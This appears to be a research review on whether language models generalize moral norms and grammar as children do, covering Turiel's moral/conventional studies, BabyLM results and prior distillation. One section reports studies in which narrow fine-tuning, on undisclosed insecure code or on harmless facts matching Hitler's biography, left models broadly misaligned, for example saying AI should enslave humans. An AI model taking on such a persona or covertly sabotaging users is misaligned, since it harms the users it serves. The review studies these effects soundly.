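Children generalize some norms more widely than others. A four-year-old who knows that their school forbids both hitting and wearing pajamas will usually say that hitting would also be wrong at another school, but that pajamas would be fine there if that school allowed them.

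The psychologist Elliot Turiel began testing this in the 1970s. His teacher Lawrence Kohlberg, like Jean Piaget before him, thought young children treated all rules alike. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Moral/Conventional Distinction* explains, Turiel told children about a transgression and asked whether it would still be wrong in another place or time, and whether it would be if someone in authority permitted it. He classified a child's judgment as moral if the child answered yes to both questions, and as conventional if the child answered no to both. By age four, and often earlier, most children answered differently about hitting and stealing than about chewing gum in class.

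It isn't obvious how children learn this. Partington and colleagues cite research on conversations between parents and young children, which found that parents rarely teach moral rules explicitly. When they do, they usually say something like "no!" or "don't!", which doesn't tell the child whether the rule also applies elsewhere. Turiel thought that children work it out from consequences, since they can see that a punch hurts. Dahl and Srinivasan (2026), in *Moral Development*, report that three- and four-year-olds typically say hitting would be wrong even if adults allowed it, and that children justify such judgments by pointing to the harm.

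Nichols proposed instead that children treat rules as moral when strong feelings back them. He asked people about a dinner guest who spits in his water glass before drinking from it. They tended to treat this like a moral transgression rather than a breach of etiquette, even when the hosts had said that anyone could spit in their food or drink. But when Royzman, Leeman and Baron repeated the experiment and asked whether the spitting had negatively affected anyone, 71 percent of participants said it had affected the other guests. So harm might explain this case too.

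The difference between the two explanations matters for teaching a machine. A learner that extends norms according to harm and one that extends them according to disgust would agree about punches, stolen toys and most other cases a parent would think to mention. But they could disagree about whether it is wrong for a family to eat its dog after a car has killed it.

### Where do people disagree?

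Jonathan Haidt put that case and others like it to people in Philadelphia and in two Brazilian cities, Porto Alegre and Recife. People in Recife, the poorest and least westernized of the three, were the most likely to treat such acts as moral wrongs. But social class made a bigger difference than city, and poorer people were more inclined to moralize in all three. Haidt's questions differed somewhat from Turiel's, which makes the results harder to compare. Two later studies by Berniūnas and colleagues used questions closer to Turiel's, and their participants also gave the moral pattern of answers about many acts they considered harmless. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy concludes that nobody yet knows whether Turiel's definition of morality holds across cultures.

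Some apparent disagreements about values are really about facts. Richard Shweder found that people he studied in India thought it seriously wrong for a son to eat chicken the day after his father's death, whereas Americans saw nothing wrong with it. Turiel and his colleagues replied that the Indian participants believed the meal would keep the father's soul from receiving salvation. Anyone who believed that would have reason to object, so both groups might generalize a concern about harm in the same way but hold different beliefs about what causes harm.

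People across cultures also agree on a good deal. Yazdi (2022), in *The Role of Culture in the Development of Prejudice and Moral Reasoning*, found that children from Canada, India, Iran and Korea distinguished morality from convention when the questions combined standard examples with ones adapted to each culture. According to Dahl and Srinivasan, all communities care about protecting people's welfare, and most children everywhere think unprovoked violence is wrong. People disagree about which creatures count morally, which authorities to obey, and whether force is acceptable to defend one's honour.

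People from the same population can also split almost evenly on moral dilemmas. In four experiments reported in *Learning from outcomes shapes reliance on moral rules versus cost–benefit reasoning*, 50 to 55 percent of participants chose the option with the best overall consequences in their first dilemma, and the rest followed a moral rule.

Disagreement may affect how people generalize values. Ayars and Nichols, in *Rational learners and metaethics*, found that people use consensus as evidence of whether a moral claim is universally true. If children do this too, a child whose neighbours all condemn something would conclude that it is wrong everywhere. A language model trained on text from much of the world would encounter disagreement about the same thing and, reasoning the same way, would reach a more relativist view. The difference in data could therefore matter even if the learners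 were otherwise identical.

### Small changes in wording

Language models can predict many human moral judgments very well. In 2023, Dillion and colleagues found that moral ratings of 464 scenarios by OpenAI's GPT-3.5 correlated at 0.95 with people's. But those scenarios came from published studies, so the model might have learned what people say about familiar wordings without learning which features of a situation matter to them.

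Schröder, Morgenroth and colleagues (2025) checked this in *Large Language Models Do Not Simulate Human Psychology* by changing a few words, or sometimes a single letter, in 30 of the scenarios so that the meaning changed a lot. They asked 374 Americans to rate either the original or the reworded versions from −4 (extremely unethical) to +4 (extremely ethical). Four models rated both versions ten times each. They told both the people and the models that strange words were not errors.

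| Original behaviour | Changed to | People's average rating | GPT-4o-mini's average rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cutting off an elder's beard to shame him | to shave him | −2.9 → 0.5 | −3.9 → −3.8 |
| Setting traps to kill stray cats | rats | −2.8 → 1.2 | −4.0 → −1.6 |
| Campaigning to free wrongfully convicted prisoners | rightfully convicted | 2.6 → −1.4 | 3.9 → 3.8 |
| Finding a briefcase and looking for its owner | its key | 3.4 → −0.5 | 3.6 → 3.7 |
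| Copying a classmate's exam answers | exam notes | −2.2 → −1.3 | −3.8 → −2.4 |

On average, rewording a scenario changed ratings by 2.20 points for people, 0.42 for GPT-4o-mini, 0.75 for GPT-3.5 and 1.18 for Meta's Llama 3.1. The models' sensitivity varied across scenarios, and GPT-4o-mini reacted slightly more than people did to the change from exam answers to notes.

On the original scenarios, all four models' ratings correlated with people's at 0.97 or higher. On the reworded ones, the correlations fell to between 0.46 and 0.64. People's ratings of the two versions correlated at 0.54, so a model that gave each reworded scenario the human rating for the original would also have scored 0.54. The two GPT models did no better than that, and the other two did only a little better.

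Schröder and colleagues conclude that the models generalize by similarity of wording rather than meaning. People in the same experiment behaved differently, which is reasonable evidence that the models have a bias people don't share. It is less clear that the bias concerns values, because a model that took "shave" for a misprint of "shame" would give the wrong rating even if it cared about elders' dignity exactly as people do. The experiment also measured the models' existing judgments, not how they would extend a newly taught norm.

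The fourth model, CENTAUR, is the most relevant to humanlike training data because it is a version of Llama 3.1 fine-tuned on about 10 million human responses from 160 psychology experiments. Rewording moved its ratings by 1.25 points on average, nearly the same as for ordinary Llama. Its correlation with people on the reworded scenarios was slightly lower, at 0.61 compared with 0.64 for ordinary Llama. So fine-tuning on a large amount of human behavioural data did little to make these judgments more humanlike.

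The differences between models suggest that the bias isn't a fixed property of language models. One statistical test did not detect a difference between people's overall sensitivity to rewording and that of Llama or CENTAUR, but with only 30 scenarios it could easily have missed one. Another test did find that wording affected these two models differently from people. All four models are old, since even CENTAUR uses a base model from 2024, and much more capable models may well take into account that a mosquito has replaced the neighbour outside the lift. The results are better evidence that a high correlation on familiar scenarios can hide a difference than evidence of how today's models would do.

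The framing of a scenario can also shift models' moral judgments more than people's, according to work by Garcia and colleagues that Schröder and colleagues cite. Insensitivity to meaning and oversensitivity to framing are both consistent with a model following the wording too closely. Delphi, a model that Jiang and colleagues trained on crowdsourced moral judgments, adjusted better to subtle changes in context than general-purpose models such as GPT-4, but it also picked up cultural biases from its training data.

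### Exaggerated biases

Language models also treat doing harm differently from allowing it, sometimes more so than people do. *Large language models show amplified cognitive biases in moral decision-making* (Cheung, Maier and Lieder, 2025) compared language models with a representative sample of 285 Americans on 22 dilemmas. When a moral rule conflicted with achieving the best overall outcome, the models were more inclined than the participants to recommend doing nothing (omission bias). In dilemmas that set self-interest against the common good, the models were more altruistic than the participants.

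The models exaggerated omission bias, a human tendency. A follow-up with 474 people found that most of the models also had a bias toward answering "no", which people did not share. The models' advice could therefore reverse when the question changed from whether to do something to whether to refrain from it. Both biases appeared again in everyday dilemmas adapted from posts on Reddit.

Cheung and colleagues compared models with and without fine-tuning and traced the biases mainly to the training that turns a language model into a chatbot. If they are right, more childlike pretraining data would not remove these biases if developers kept the later training the same.

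### When a narrow lesson changes everything

Betley, Tan and colleagues (2025) found a much more dramatic failure of generalization, which they called *Emergent Misalignment*. They fine-tuned GPT-4o, OpenAI's main model in 2024, on 6,000 examples in which a user asked for coding help and the assistant supplied code with security holes without disclosing them. The examples contained nothing about ethics or politics. On a selected set of open questions unrelated to programming, the fine-tuned model gave misaligned answers about 20 percent of the time, such as that AI should enslave humans, while the original model gave none.

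The apparent intention behind the code affected what the model learned. In a control experiment, the assistant wrote the same insecure code, but the user had requested it for a computer security class. Training on these examples did not make the model broadly misaligned.

The broad lesson is surprising under the size principle. All 6,000 examples were about code, so even if "harm the user in any way you can" covered only twice as many kinds of case as "write insecure code", the examples would favour the narrow rule by $2^{6000}$ to 1. But fine-tuning normally scores a model on its responses, not on predicting which requests the developers chose, so the model isn't rewarded for learning that every request was about code. If this is part of the explanation, some of the difference from people comes from the training objective rather than the training data.

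People draw broad conclusions from narrow misconduct when they judge somebody else. Even infants infer something about a person's moral character from how she treats others, according to *Infants make moral character inferences in multi-agent social interactions*, although it remains open whether they expect someone who behaves badly in one way to behave badly in others. Someone who learned that a programmer had secretly sabotaged his customers' software would probably expect him to be dishonest elsewhere, but not if he had written the same code for a class. The fine-tuned model's answers fit the same pattern, except that the model took on the character instead of only predicting it. A person who had to write bad code at work might become more cynical, but almost certainly wouldn't start to recommend enslaving humanity.

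In *Weird Generalization and Inductive Backdoors* (2025), Betley and colleagues showed that even harmless training data can change a model's behavior broadly. They fine-tuned a model to give outdated names for bird species, and it began to behave as if it were living in the 19th century, citing the electrical telegraph as a major recent invention. In another experiment, they fine-tuned a model on 90 individually harmless facts that matched Adolf Hitler's biography, such as a fondness for Wagner. The model adopted Hitler's persona and became broadly misaligned.

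A person who learned some old bird names would still know what year it was. But people do make similar inferences, and anyone who found those names in an undated letter would reasonably guess that the letter was old. The model seems to have taken the names as evidence about who was speaking, whereas a person would have taken them as a lesson about birds. Pretraining gives a model a lot of practice at working out who wrote a text, because that helps it predict the next word. A child also learns to tell speakers apart, but remains the same person while doing so.

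Neither of these papers included a human comparison, so the contrast with people rests on common sense. Researchers could test it by giving people the same examples, then asking some to continue as the author would and others to answer new questions as themselves. If the first group's answers resembled the model's and the second group's did not, the model would be making a humanlike inference but, unlike people, applying it to itself.

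## Does a smaller data budget change a learner's biases?

Size is the easiest feature of a child's data to copy, since a developer could stop pretraining after 100 million words. That would leave a network's built-in bias unchanged but give it more influence, because a smaller dataset rules out fewer ways of generalizing.

The question "Is the dog that is barking hungry?" is evidence that speakers turn statements into questions by moving the "is" of the main clause. Suppose, again with made-up numbers, that one such question turns up in every 10 million words, and that each one doubles a learner's odds in favour of this rule. A child starts at 99 to 1 in favour and a network at 99 to 1 against. After 10 million words, the child gives the rule a probability of 99.5 percent and the network gives it 2 percent. After 100 million words, the network is at 91 percent, and after a billion the two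 are practically identical. So the network resembles the child least when both have had little data.

Linguists who study innate bias want networks trained on small data budgets. Children learn the right grammatical rules from speech that also fits many wrong ones, and nativists conclude that children must have an innate preference for the right ones. A network with no built-in knowledge of language could challenge that conclusion by learning the same rules. But as Wilcox and colleagues point out, the result counts against nativism only if the network gets no more examples than a child does. A network trained on thousands of times more sentences may get plenty of evidence that no child ever hears, perhaps even from linguistics textbooks that discuss the crucial examples.

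If the kind of data stays the same, built-in bias and data budget can combine in four ways:

| | Small budget | Large budget |
|---|---|---|
| Humanlike built-in bias | Generalizes like a person, even where the data fit several rules | Generalizes like a person, with less need for its bias |
| Unhumanlike built-in bias | Generalizes in its own way wherever the data fit several rules | Agrees with people where the data settle the matter, and generalizes in its own way elsewhere |

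A smaller data budget moves a learner from right to left in this table, but not from the bottom row to the top. The networks in *How poor is the stimulus?* leaned toward word-order rules, so they seem to belong in the bottom row. Cutting the data budget for a learner like that would make its generalization less humanlike.

Models of how languages change over time show how far this effect can go. Each learner infers a language from a limited sample of the previous learner's sentences and then produces a sample for the next learner. Suppose the learners are Bayesian, and each picks a language $h'$ with the probability $P(h' \mid d)$ that it gives the language after seeing the data $d$. If the languages in one generation follow the learners' prior $P(h)$, so do the languages in the next:

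$$\sum_h P(h) \sum_d P(d \mid h)\,P(h' \mid d) = \sum_d P(d)\,P(h' \mid d) = P(h')$$

The process can therefore converge on the prior. *Compositionality and systematicity emerge from iterated learning in deep linear networks* describes two earlier Bayesian models in which the influence of the first dataset disappeared over the generations and only the prior mattered.

### Simple words and a better bias

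Developmental training changes the kind of data as well as the amount, so it may help where a smaller budget alone would not. A network learns biases during pretraining, so the right text could teach it to prefer the rules that children prefer.

Mueller and Linzen (2023), in *How to Plant Trees in LMs*, tested this with copies of T5, a language model that learns by filling in missing stretches of text. They pretrained the copies on different kinds of English, then fine-tuned each on 100,000 examples of turning sentences into questions. In every example, the main clause's helping verb was also the first helping verb in the sentence, so both rules fit. The models generally learned this task perfectly. The researchers then tested them on sentences in which another helping verb came first.

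After pretraining on 5 million words of child-directed speech, the best version moved the right verb 73 percent of the time. After about 10 million words of Wikipedia, the same network did so only 46 percent of the time. To get above 50 percent, it needed 100 million words of general web text or Simple English Wikipedia, or a billion words of ordinary Wikipedia.

This is good evidence that the kind of data can change a learner's bias, because the architecture and the objective stayed the same. But the benefit may come from simple language rather than from anything specific to how parents talk to children, since Simple English Wikipedia also worked better than ordinary Wikipedia. Mueller and Linzen suggest that a small vocabulary makes each word appear in more contexts, and that short sentences have a more obvious structure.

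Built-in bias still mattered, since a version with two layers in each half of the network instead of eight reached only 49 percent with the same child-directed speech. The eight-layer network's result also fits poorly with *How poor is the stimulus?*, where similar data did not produce the children's preference. This may be partly because those networks learned by predicting the next word rather than by filling in gaps. The kind of text mattered much less on a second task, turning active sentences into passive ones, where most of the larger datasets led to nearly perfect scores.

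When Mueller and Linzen added the child-directed speech to 100 million words of web text, the score went from 67 to 60 percent, which was not a significant change. They suggest training on the child-directed speech first, until the bias appears, and then on the larger corpus. This could help a developer who wants a model with both the childlike bias and the knowledge in a large corpus.

### Which rule does the model prefer?

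The most direct test of how the data budget affects bias is the Mixed Signals Generalization Set (MSGS), which Warstadt, Zhang and colleagues designed for this purpose in *Learning Which Features Matter* (2020). It consists of 20 sorting tasks, each pairing one of four grammatical features with one of five surface features. In one task, every training sentence with an adjective also contains the word "the", and no other sentence does. "The big dog barked" belongs in one class and "A dog barked" in the other. After fine-tuning on such sentences, the model has to sort "A big dog barked" and "The dog barked". If it puts "A big dog barked" in the same class as "The big dog barked", it has learned the grammatical rule. If it puts "The dog barked" there instead, it has learned the surface rule.

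The score is the correlation between the model's answers and the answers the linguistic rule gives. A score of 1 means the model always followed the linguistic rule, −1 means it always followed the surface rule, and 0 means it had no overall preference. If both classes are the same size and the model follows the linguistic rule in the same share $p$ of cases in each, the score is $2p - 1$. A score of 0.5 would then mean it followed the linguistic rule three times out of four.

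A model can't show a bias toward a feature that it can't detect, so the researchers also ran control tasks in which only one rule fit the training sentences. They left out the results of any model that failed the control for a feature.

"Learning Which Features Matter" tested RoBERTa, a language model from 2019 that learns by restoring hidden words. The study compared twelve versions trained on between 1 million and 1 billion words from Wikipedia and self-published books with the public version, which was trained on about 30 billion words. Only the public version preferred linguistic rules with any consistency, and even it often followed the surface rule. The models trained on less text mostly preferred surface rules.

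Yet most of these models passed the controls. A model trained on 1 million words could usually learn to sort sentences by a grammatical feature when only that feature worked, but it used a surface feature when either would work. Models needed far more data to prefer grammatical features than to recognize them.

The same could happen with values. A model that can recognize ownership might still learn the objection rule from the twelve scenes about borrowing.

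The researchers also measured how much it took to change a model's preference. They replaced a small share of the ambiguous training sentences with telling ones, which fit only the linguistic rule. The table shows roughly how many telling examples in 10,000 it took before models generally switched to the linguistic rule:

| Words in pretraining | Telling examples needed |
|---|---|
| 1 million | More than 100 |
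| 10 million | 30 to 100 |
| 100 million | 30 to 100 |
| 1 billion | 10 to 30 |
| About 30 billion | About 10 or fewer |

This comes close to measuring how easily a model can be taught, which is what the case for developmental training depends on, and here larger data budgets made teaching easier. But the smaller models had not trained on childlike text, and Mueller and Linzen's results suggest that the kind of text could make a large difference. The researchers also used smaller networks for the smaller datasets, so some of the effect may come from network size.

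The preferences varied a lot between features. Most models ignored sentence length even without any examples that ruled it out, but they strongly preferred to sort sentences by whether the words were capitalized, as in a headline.

### The same budget with different learners

The 2023 BabyLM Challenge included a version of MSGS, which allowed comparisons between different learners on the same data budget. The organizers, Warstadt and colleagues, also tested two models with much larger budgets.

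| Model | Pretraining data | Official MSGS score |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 2, 70 billion parameters | 2 trillion tokens | 0.26 |
| RoBERTa, public version | About 30 billion words | 0.24 |
| Best baseline | 100 million words | 0.13 |
| ELC-BERT | 100 million words | 0.47 |
| Contextualizer | 100 million words | 0.58 |
| Best baseline | 10 million words | 0.10 |
| ELC-BERT | 10 million words | 0.29 |

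Among the models trained on 100 million words, the score ranged from 0.13 to 0.58 because of differences in the learner and the training method. ELC-BERT has an unusual architecture, in which training determines how much each layer takes from every earlier layer. Its developers also ran it through the 100-million-word corpus more than 450 times. Contextualizer's developers combined pieces of text from different contexts into new training examples 40 times over, producing as many examples as a corpus of 4 billion words would. Neither method is much like childhood. Children hear about 100 million words in their first twelve years, but they don't hear them all hundreds of times.

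Neither model in the table scored higher with a budget of 10 million words than with 100 million. *Mean BERTs make erratic language teachers* (2023) reports that BootBERT, another entry in the challenge, officially scored 0.28 with 100 million words and −0.10 with 10 million.

The official scores probably make all these models look more inclined toward linguistic rules than they are. *Not all layers are equally as important* (Charpentier and Samuel, 2023), the paper that introduced ELC-BERT, reports a score of −0.26 for the model trained on 100 million words, which indicates a preference for surface rules. It reports −0.42 for the architecture ELC-BERT builds on and −0.66 for a RoBERTa trained on the same corpus. The official scores are probably higher because they include the control tasks, where only one rule fits and a high score is easy. The challenge seems to have used three linguistic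 and two surface features, which makes six ambiguous tasks and five controls. A model that scored 1 on every control and had no preference on the ambiguous tasks would average $5/11$, or about 0.45.

By that standard, Llama 2 was biased toward surface rules despite being trained on 2 trillion tokens, ELC-BERT had almost no bias, and only Contextualizer was biased toward linguistic rules, though slightly. This is a rough calculation, and ELC-BERT's scores varied greatly between fine-tuning runs. But Charpentier and Samuel's own figures also show that learners trained on the same data can have quite different biases, so the table's main lesson still holds.

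None of these studies gave the test to people, so nobody knows what a humanlike score would be, and it needn't be 1. Someone sorting sentences into two piles, one of them in title case, would probably notice the capital letters before the tense of the main verb. MSGS measures a preference for rules that linguists consider more useful for understanding language, and people may not share that preference in every task.

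### Putting the bias in first

If the learner matters so much, researchers could try to give it a humanlike bias directly and only then train it on a small corpus. McCoy and Griffiths (2025), in *Modeling rapid language learning by distilling Bayesian priors into artificial neural networks*, developed a way of doing this, which they call inductive bias distillation. It is also known as prior distillation, because it starts from a prior that the researchers have written down:

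1. The researchers define a prior over simple artificial languages. A language is a set of strings that follow a rule, such as "an A, then one or more Cs, then either an F or a B". The rules combine a few basic operations, such as repeating something or choosing between two options, and rules with fewer operations are more probable.
2. A computer draws languages at random from this prior and generates example strings from each one.
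3. A copy of the network trains on some strings from one language and then takes a test on other strings from the same language.
4. The computer discards the copy and adjusts the original network's starting weights so that a new copy would do better on the test. It repeats steps 3 and 4 with 25,000 languages.
5. The network, with its new starting weights, trains on the data that the researchers actually want it to learn.

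Steps 3 and 4 are a form of meta-learning, or learning to learn. If $\theta$ stands for the starting weights, each adjustment is

$$\theta \leftarrow \theta - \eta\,\nabla_\theta\, L_{\text{test}}\big(\text{Train}(\theta, D_{\text{train}})\big)$$

where $L_{\text{test}}$ is the trained copy's error on the test strings and $\eta$ is the size of the step. In ordinary pretraining, the network would get credit for knowing the languages it had already seen. Here it gets credit only for how well a copy does after a short lesson, which rewards starting weights that make new languages easy to learn. McCoy and Griffiths also tried ordinary pretraining and found that it did not work well for this purpose.

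They tested the network on 56 artificial languages that another team had used to test a Bayesian learner. The network learned from nearly as few examples as the Bayesian learner, while the same network with random starting weights needed about ten times as many. It was also much faster, taking at most five minutes per language, while the Bayesian learner took between a minute and a week.

The network then trained on 8.6 million words of child-directed speech. McCoy and Griffiths measured its perplexity, which is roughly the number of equally likely words it is choosing among when it predicts the next one. The distilled bias reduced perplexity only from 19.75 to 19.66. It could make a larger difference when data was scarce. In the paper's 2023 preprint, a small network trained on a thirty-second of the corpus, about 270,000 words, had a perplexity of 57.4 without the distilled bias and 51.2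 with it. This fits the argument that a smaller budget gives bias more influence, but the overall pattern was less consistent, and the largest networks gained little from the bias when they had very little data.

The network also became better at long, nested phrases such as "the book on the chair in the room". This makes sense because the prior included repetition as an operation. When the researchers removed repetition from the prior, the network did worse on artificial languages that needed it and, on average, on nested English phrases. Removing another operation, which lets two parts of a string match, did not have the predicted effect on English. The researchers concluded that distillation reliably transfers a bias within the kind of data used for meta-learning, but that its effects on other data are harder to predict.

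### What did the network really learn?

Other researchers doubt that the network acquired the prior. In *Meta-Learning Neural Mechanisms rather than Bayesian Priors*, Goodale, Mascarenhas and Lakretz (2025) meta-trained networks on 5,000 artificial languages. Some networks were trained mostly on simple languages and others mostly on complicated ones. If meta-learning transferred a preference for simplicity, the first group should have done better afterwards, but there was no real difference between them.

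Practising on a single language could also help as much as practising on all 5,000, as long as that language required a useful skill. One such language contains only strings with equal numbers of As, Bs and Cs in that order, so a network has to count. Goodale and colleagues think the network acquires a mechanism for counting, which it can reuse later. In support of this, they found no benefit in a type of network that can't learn to count this way. The evidence is indirect, because they didn't look inside the networks for counters. But their explanation would also account for McCoy and Griffiths's result with repetition, since a network that never practised repetition would lack the mechanism for it.

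In a comment on the paper, Well, Tarshish and colleagues (2026) object that the method gives the network a good starting point, not a prior. A Bayesian learner uses its prior throughout learning, whereas this network moves away from its starting point and is trained only to fit the data. McCoy and Griffiths had trained it on each language for only 6 to 15 passes through the examples. When Well and colleagues trained it for longer, it began to overfit, improving on the training strings but getting worse on new ones.

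They also tested the network on strings of As followed by an equal number of Bs. After 1,000 examples, it had a perfect score on the original measure, which considers only the 25 most common strings. But it stopped writing Bs at the right point only for strings with up to 38 As, while the Bayesian learner could handle any number. After 100,000 examples, the network's limit had risen only to 45 As.

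One could reply that stopping early acts as a prior, because it keeps the network close to its starting weights. Well and colleagues point out that a mathematical result along these lines holds only for much simpler models. Even if it applied here, the resulting prior might not be the one the researchers chose.

Distillation could still be useful even if it doesn't copy a prior faithfully. It is at least an attempt to move a learner from the bottom row of our table to the top, which a smaller data budget can't do. Marinescu, McCoy and Griffiths (2024), in *Distilling Symbolic Priors for Concept Learning into Neural Networks*, applied it to learning concepts from a few examples, a task closer to learning norms than learning grammar is.

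To apply this method to values, researchers would first have to write down a humanlike prior over norms, and the experiments on how people learn rules offer a start. They could then generate thousands of invented norms, most of which forbid causing some outcome and only a few of which forbid allowing it, and have a network practise learning them. If Goodale and colleagues are right, though, the network might learn a skill, such as keeping track of who owns what, without gaining any particular preference for rules about ownership.

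## Do language models trained on a child's share of words generalize like people?

The BabyLM Challenge, which supplied some of the scores in the last section, has produced much of the evidence on this question. Every year since 2023, its organizers have invited researchers to train the best language model they can on at most 100 million words or at most 10 million. They want to find more efficient ways to train models in general and to develop models that psychologists can use to study how children learn.

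Entrants can use the organizers' corpus or put together their own. Gul, Cotterell and colleagues (2026), in *BabyLM Turns 4 and Goes Multilingual*, list the contents of the latest 100-million-word version:

| Source | Millions of words |
|---|---|
| Conversations with young children (the CHILDES archive) | 28.4 |
| Children's stories | 25.5 |
| Film subtitles | 21.8 |
| Simple English Wikipedia | 15.3 |
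| Conversations from the British National Corpus | 7.6 |
| American telephone conversations | 0.2 |

This is a rough imitation of childhood. Bazin, Barberousse and Yvon (2026), in *A retrospective analysis on the use of LLMs to study infant syntax*, point out that the CHILDES transcripts include a lot of the children's own speech, and that researchers disagree on how much of a realistic corpus should be speech. Nobody chose the text for its moral content. Gul and colleagues cite an analysis by Trhlik and colleagues, who found more toxic and hateful sentences in the earlier corpus than in the text used to train BERT, a language model from 2018. The organizers cleaned up the corpus for 2026.

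In the first two rounds, entrants could train a model on as many passes through the corpus as they liked. Since 2025, the limit has been the equivalent of ten passes. A child gets only one, although children can remember what they heard and keep learning from it.

### Nearly as good as people at grammar

BLiMP, the challenge's main grammar test, has 67,000 pairs of sentences that differ in one grammatical detail, such as "The keys are on the table" and "The keys is on the table". A model gets a pair right if it gives the correct sentence the higher probability, so random guessing would score 50 percent. Individual people score about 90 percent, and their pooled answers score 96 percent.

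The best entries in the first round came within a few points of individual people after training on 100 million words. GPT-BERT, which won the second round, learns both by predicting the next word and by filling in hidden ones. Bazin and colleagues report that it scored 86 percent with 100 million words and 81 percent with 10 million. But only about a tenth of its training data was child-directed speech, because its developers had mixed the official corpus with educational web pages and machine-written text.

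Ten times as much text therefore added only five points. Bazin and colleagues also found that models that did badly on a kind of sentence after training on 10 million words usually still did badly on it after 100 million. The models might lack the right bias, although training on far more text also seems to solve the problem.

A good BLiMP score doesn't show that a model generalizes as people do, because every sentence pair has a right answer, and the training text contains plenty of evidence for many of those answers.

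### What is the past tense of "veed"?

In 2025 the BabyLM organizers added several measures of how closely a model resembles people and awarded separate prizes for accuracy and human-likeness. *Findings of the Third BabyLM Challenge* (Charpentier, Choshen and colleagues, 2025) describes two tests that use made-up words.

In the first test, a model has to form the past tense of a made-up verb like "veed". This could be "veeded", like "need" and "needed", or "ved", like "feed" and "fed", or even "vode", a bit like "freeze" and "froze". The verb has no established past tense, so the answer depends on which pattern the learner extends. In the second test, the model turns made-up adjectives into nouns, such as turning "cormasive" into either "cormasiveness" or "cormasivity".

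Of the challenge's tests, these are the most like the twelve scenes about borrowing. In both, several rules fit what the learner has heard, and its response to a new case is judged against what people do. The organizers correlated the share of people who preferred each form with the probability the model gave that form.

A model's probabilities can correlate strongly with people's preferences even when the model is far too confident. Suppose that 60 percent of people prefer "veeded", 30 percent "ved" and 10 percent "vode". A model that gave these forms probabilities of 90, 8 and 2 percent would have a correlation of 0.94 with people on that word. Its most probable form would be the one most people prefer, but it would give that form a probability of 90 percent even though 40 percent of people prefer another.

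The organizers also tested models at intervals during training. Scores on the past-tense test did not change over the first 10 to 50 million words, then began to rise. Scores on the adjective test were not strongly related to the amount of training. So neither test suggests that models resemble people most when they have been trained on little text.

### Ten million words or a hundred million?

The 2025 human-likeness score combines the comparison on made-up words with two others. The first tests how well a model's surprisal predicts the time people take to read each word, and the results showed no strong relationship to the number of words the model had seen. The second tests whether the model learns words in the same order as children. The organizers estimated when a model learned each word by tracking its surprisal during training, and compared this with data on when children learn it.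 But they measured surprisal on sentences from web pages, which might put a model trained on speech to young children at a disadvantage.

The organizers trained several of their own models on both budgets, so results can be compared across budgets. They made three versions of GPT-BERT, with different mixes of next-word prediction and filling in hidden words, and scored each version in two ways.

| Model | How they scored it | Human-likeness, 10 million words | Human-likeness, 100 million words |
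|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-BERT, mostly next-word prediction | Next word | 18.7 | 26.5 |
| | Hidden word | 17.4 | 22.5 |
| GPT-BERT, even mixture | Next word | 16.6 | 23.2 |
| | Hidden word | 13.4 | 24.2 |
| GPT-BERT, mostly hidden words | Next word | 18.9 | 23.8 |
| | Hidden word | 9.5 | 18.5 |
| GPT-2 | Next word | 19.8 | 17.1 |

All six GPT-BERT scores were higher with 100 million words of training text than with 10 million, by an average of 7.4 points. This is some evidence that a smaller data budget makes a model less like people, but the six comparisons come from only three pairs of networks, and the networks trained on more text were also about four times as large. The scoring method also mattered. At 10 million words, the version trained mostly to predict hidden words scored 9.4 points higher when the organizers had it predict the next word, which is more than the average difference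 between the two data budgets.

GPT-2 had the same architecture at both data sizes, and its human-likeness score was 2.7 points lower with more data. With only one model at each size, that difference could easily be chance. These results give little reason to expect a benefit from training on less data, but they are too rough to rule one out.

### Accurate models that don't resemble people

The most accurate entries often scored low on human-likeness. Among models trained on 100 million words, Simple Diffusion won the accuracy prize with 58.4 on the language tasks but scored only 12.6 on human-likeness. Among those trained on 10 million words, AMLM-Hard-Decay won the accuracy prize with 58.3 but scored only 8.4 on human-likeness. MoEP, also trained on 10 million words, won the human-likeness prize with 31.5, the highest in any track, but scored only 53.2 on the language tasks.

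Across all entries, though, Charpentier and colleagues found that models with better language scores also tended to be more humanlike, except in the 10-million-word track. A close relative of AMLM-Hard-Decay also trained by hiding the words it found hard to predict, but a difference in training procedure gave it three times the human-likeness score, 26.7, with almost the same language score, 58.0.

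A number that varies this much is hard to interpret. MoEP did especially well on the order of word learning, so its prize doesn't mean that it extends patterns to new words as people do. A developer interested in generalization would do better to look at the results on made-up words separately.

### Twenty families

Even the smaller BabyLM corpus combines conversations from many homes with books and films. In "Baby Scale", Feng and colleagues trained models on data much closer to the experience of individual children. The data were transcripts of videos recorded from the child's point of view in 20 English-speaking homes, when the children were between six months and three years old. The transcripts ranged from about 1,000 tokens for one family to 725,000 for another, and totaled 2.8 million, about a year of language for a child who hears relatively little.

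The models' grammar improved with more data. Feng and colleagues tested it with Zorro, which is similar to BLiMP but uses a smaller vocabulary. Copies of GPT-2 trained on one family's data averaged 55 percent, and the copy trained on the family with the most data reached 58 percent. Training on all 20 families' data raised this to 67 percent. Pooling data from several families without increasing the total amount of text didn't consistently help.

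The models learned almost nothing about the world. When choosing between a plausible and an implausible description of an everyday situation, they scored about 50 percent, which is chance, regardless of how much of the data they had seen. They did barely better at inferring that a made-up kind of thing shares the properties of the familiar category it belongs to. Unfamiliar words can't explain this, because the tests included only items whose words all appeared in the transcripts.

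A two-year-old can learn that dropped cups fall by watching them as well as from speech. Text can also teach such things to some extent. Feng and colleagues also trained models on up to 200 million words of simple conversations that GPT-4 wrote between children and caregivers, and the models' scores rose steadily on all the tests. They suggest that the invented conversations may have richer and more varied content than real ones.

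They also checked whether the models' surprisal could predict when children learn each word. The paper's abstract reports a correlation, but in the full analysis surprisal was no better a predictor than word frequency.

### Does child-directed speech help?

If a child's data teaches humanlike biases, child-directed speech should be better training data than an equal amount of adult text. Early evidence from Huebner and colleagues (2021) suggested that it was, since language models trained on English child-directed speech could beat models trained on the same amount of Wikipedia. In *Child-Directed Language Does Not Consistently Boost Syntax Learning in Language Models* (2025), Padovani, Jumelet and colleagues repeated the comparison in English, French and German, with two training objectives and three sets of grammar tests, and found no consistent advantage.

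Bazin and colleagues reached a similar conclusion from their review of nine studies and rounds of the challenge. For example, copies of GPT-2 got the same BLiMP score whether they trained on 4.3 million words of CHILDES or of Wikipedia. They offer two explanations. Adult text may be just as informative for a language model as speech to children, in which case models and children must have quite different biases. Or children may respond to something that transcripts don't record, such as whether the person talking to them is their caretaker. Under either explanation, training a model on the words a child hears would not be enough to make it generalize like a child.

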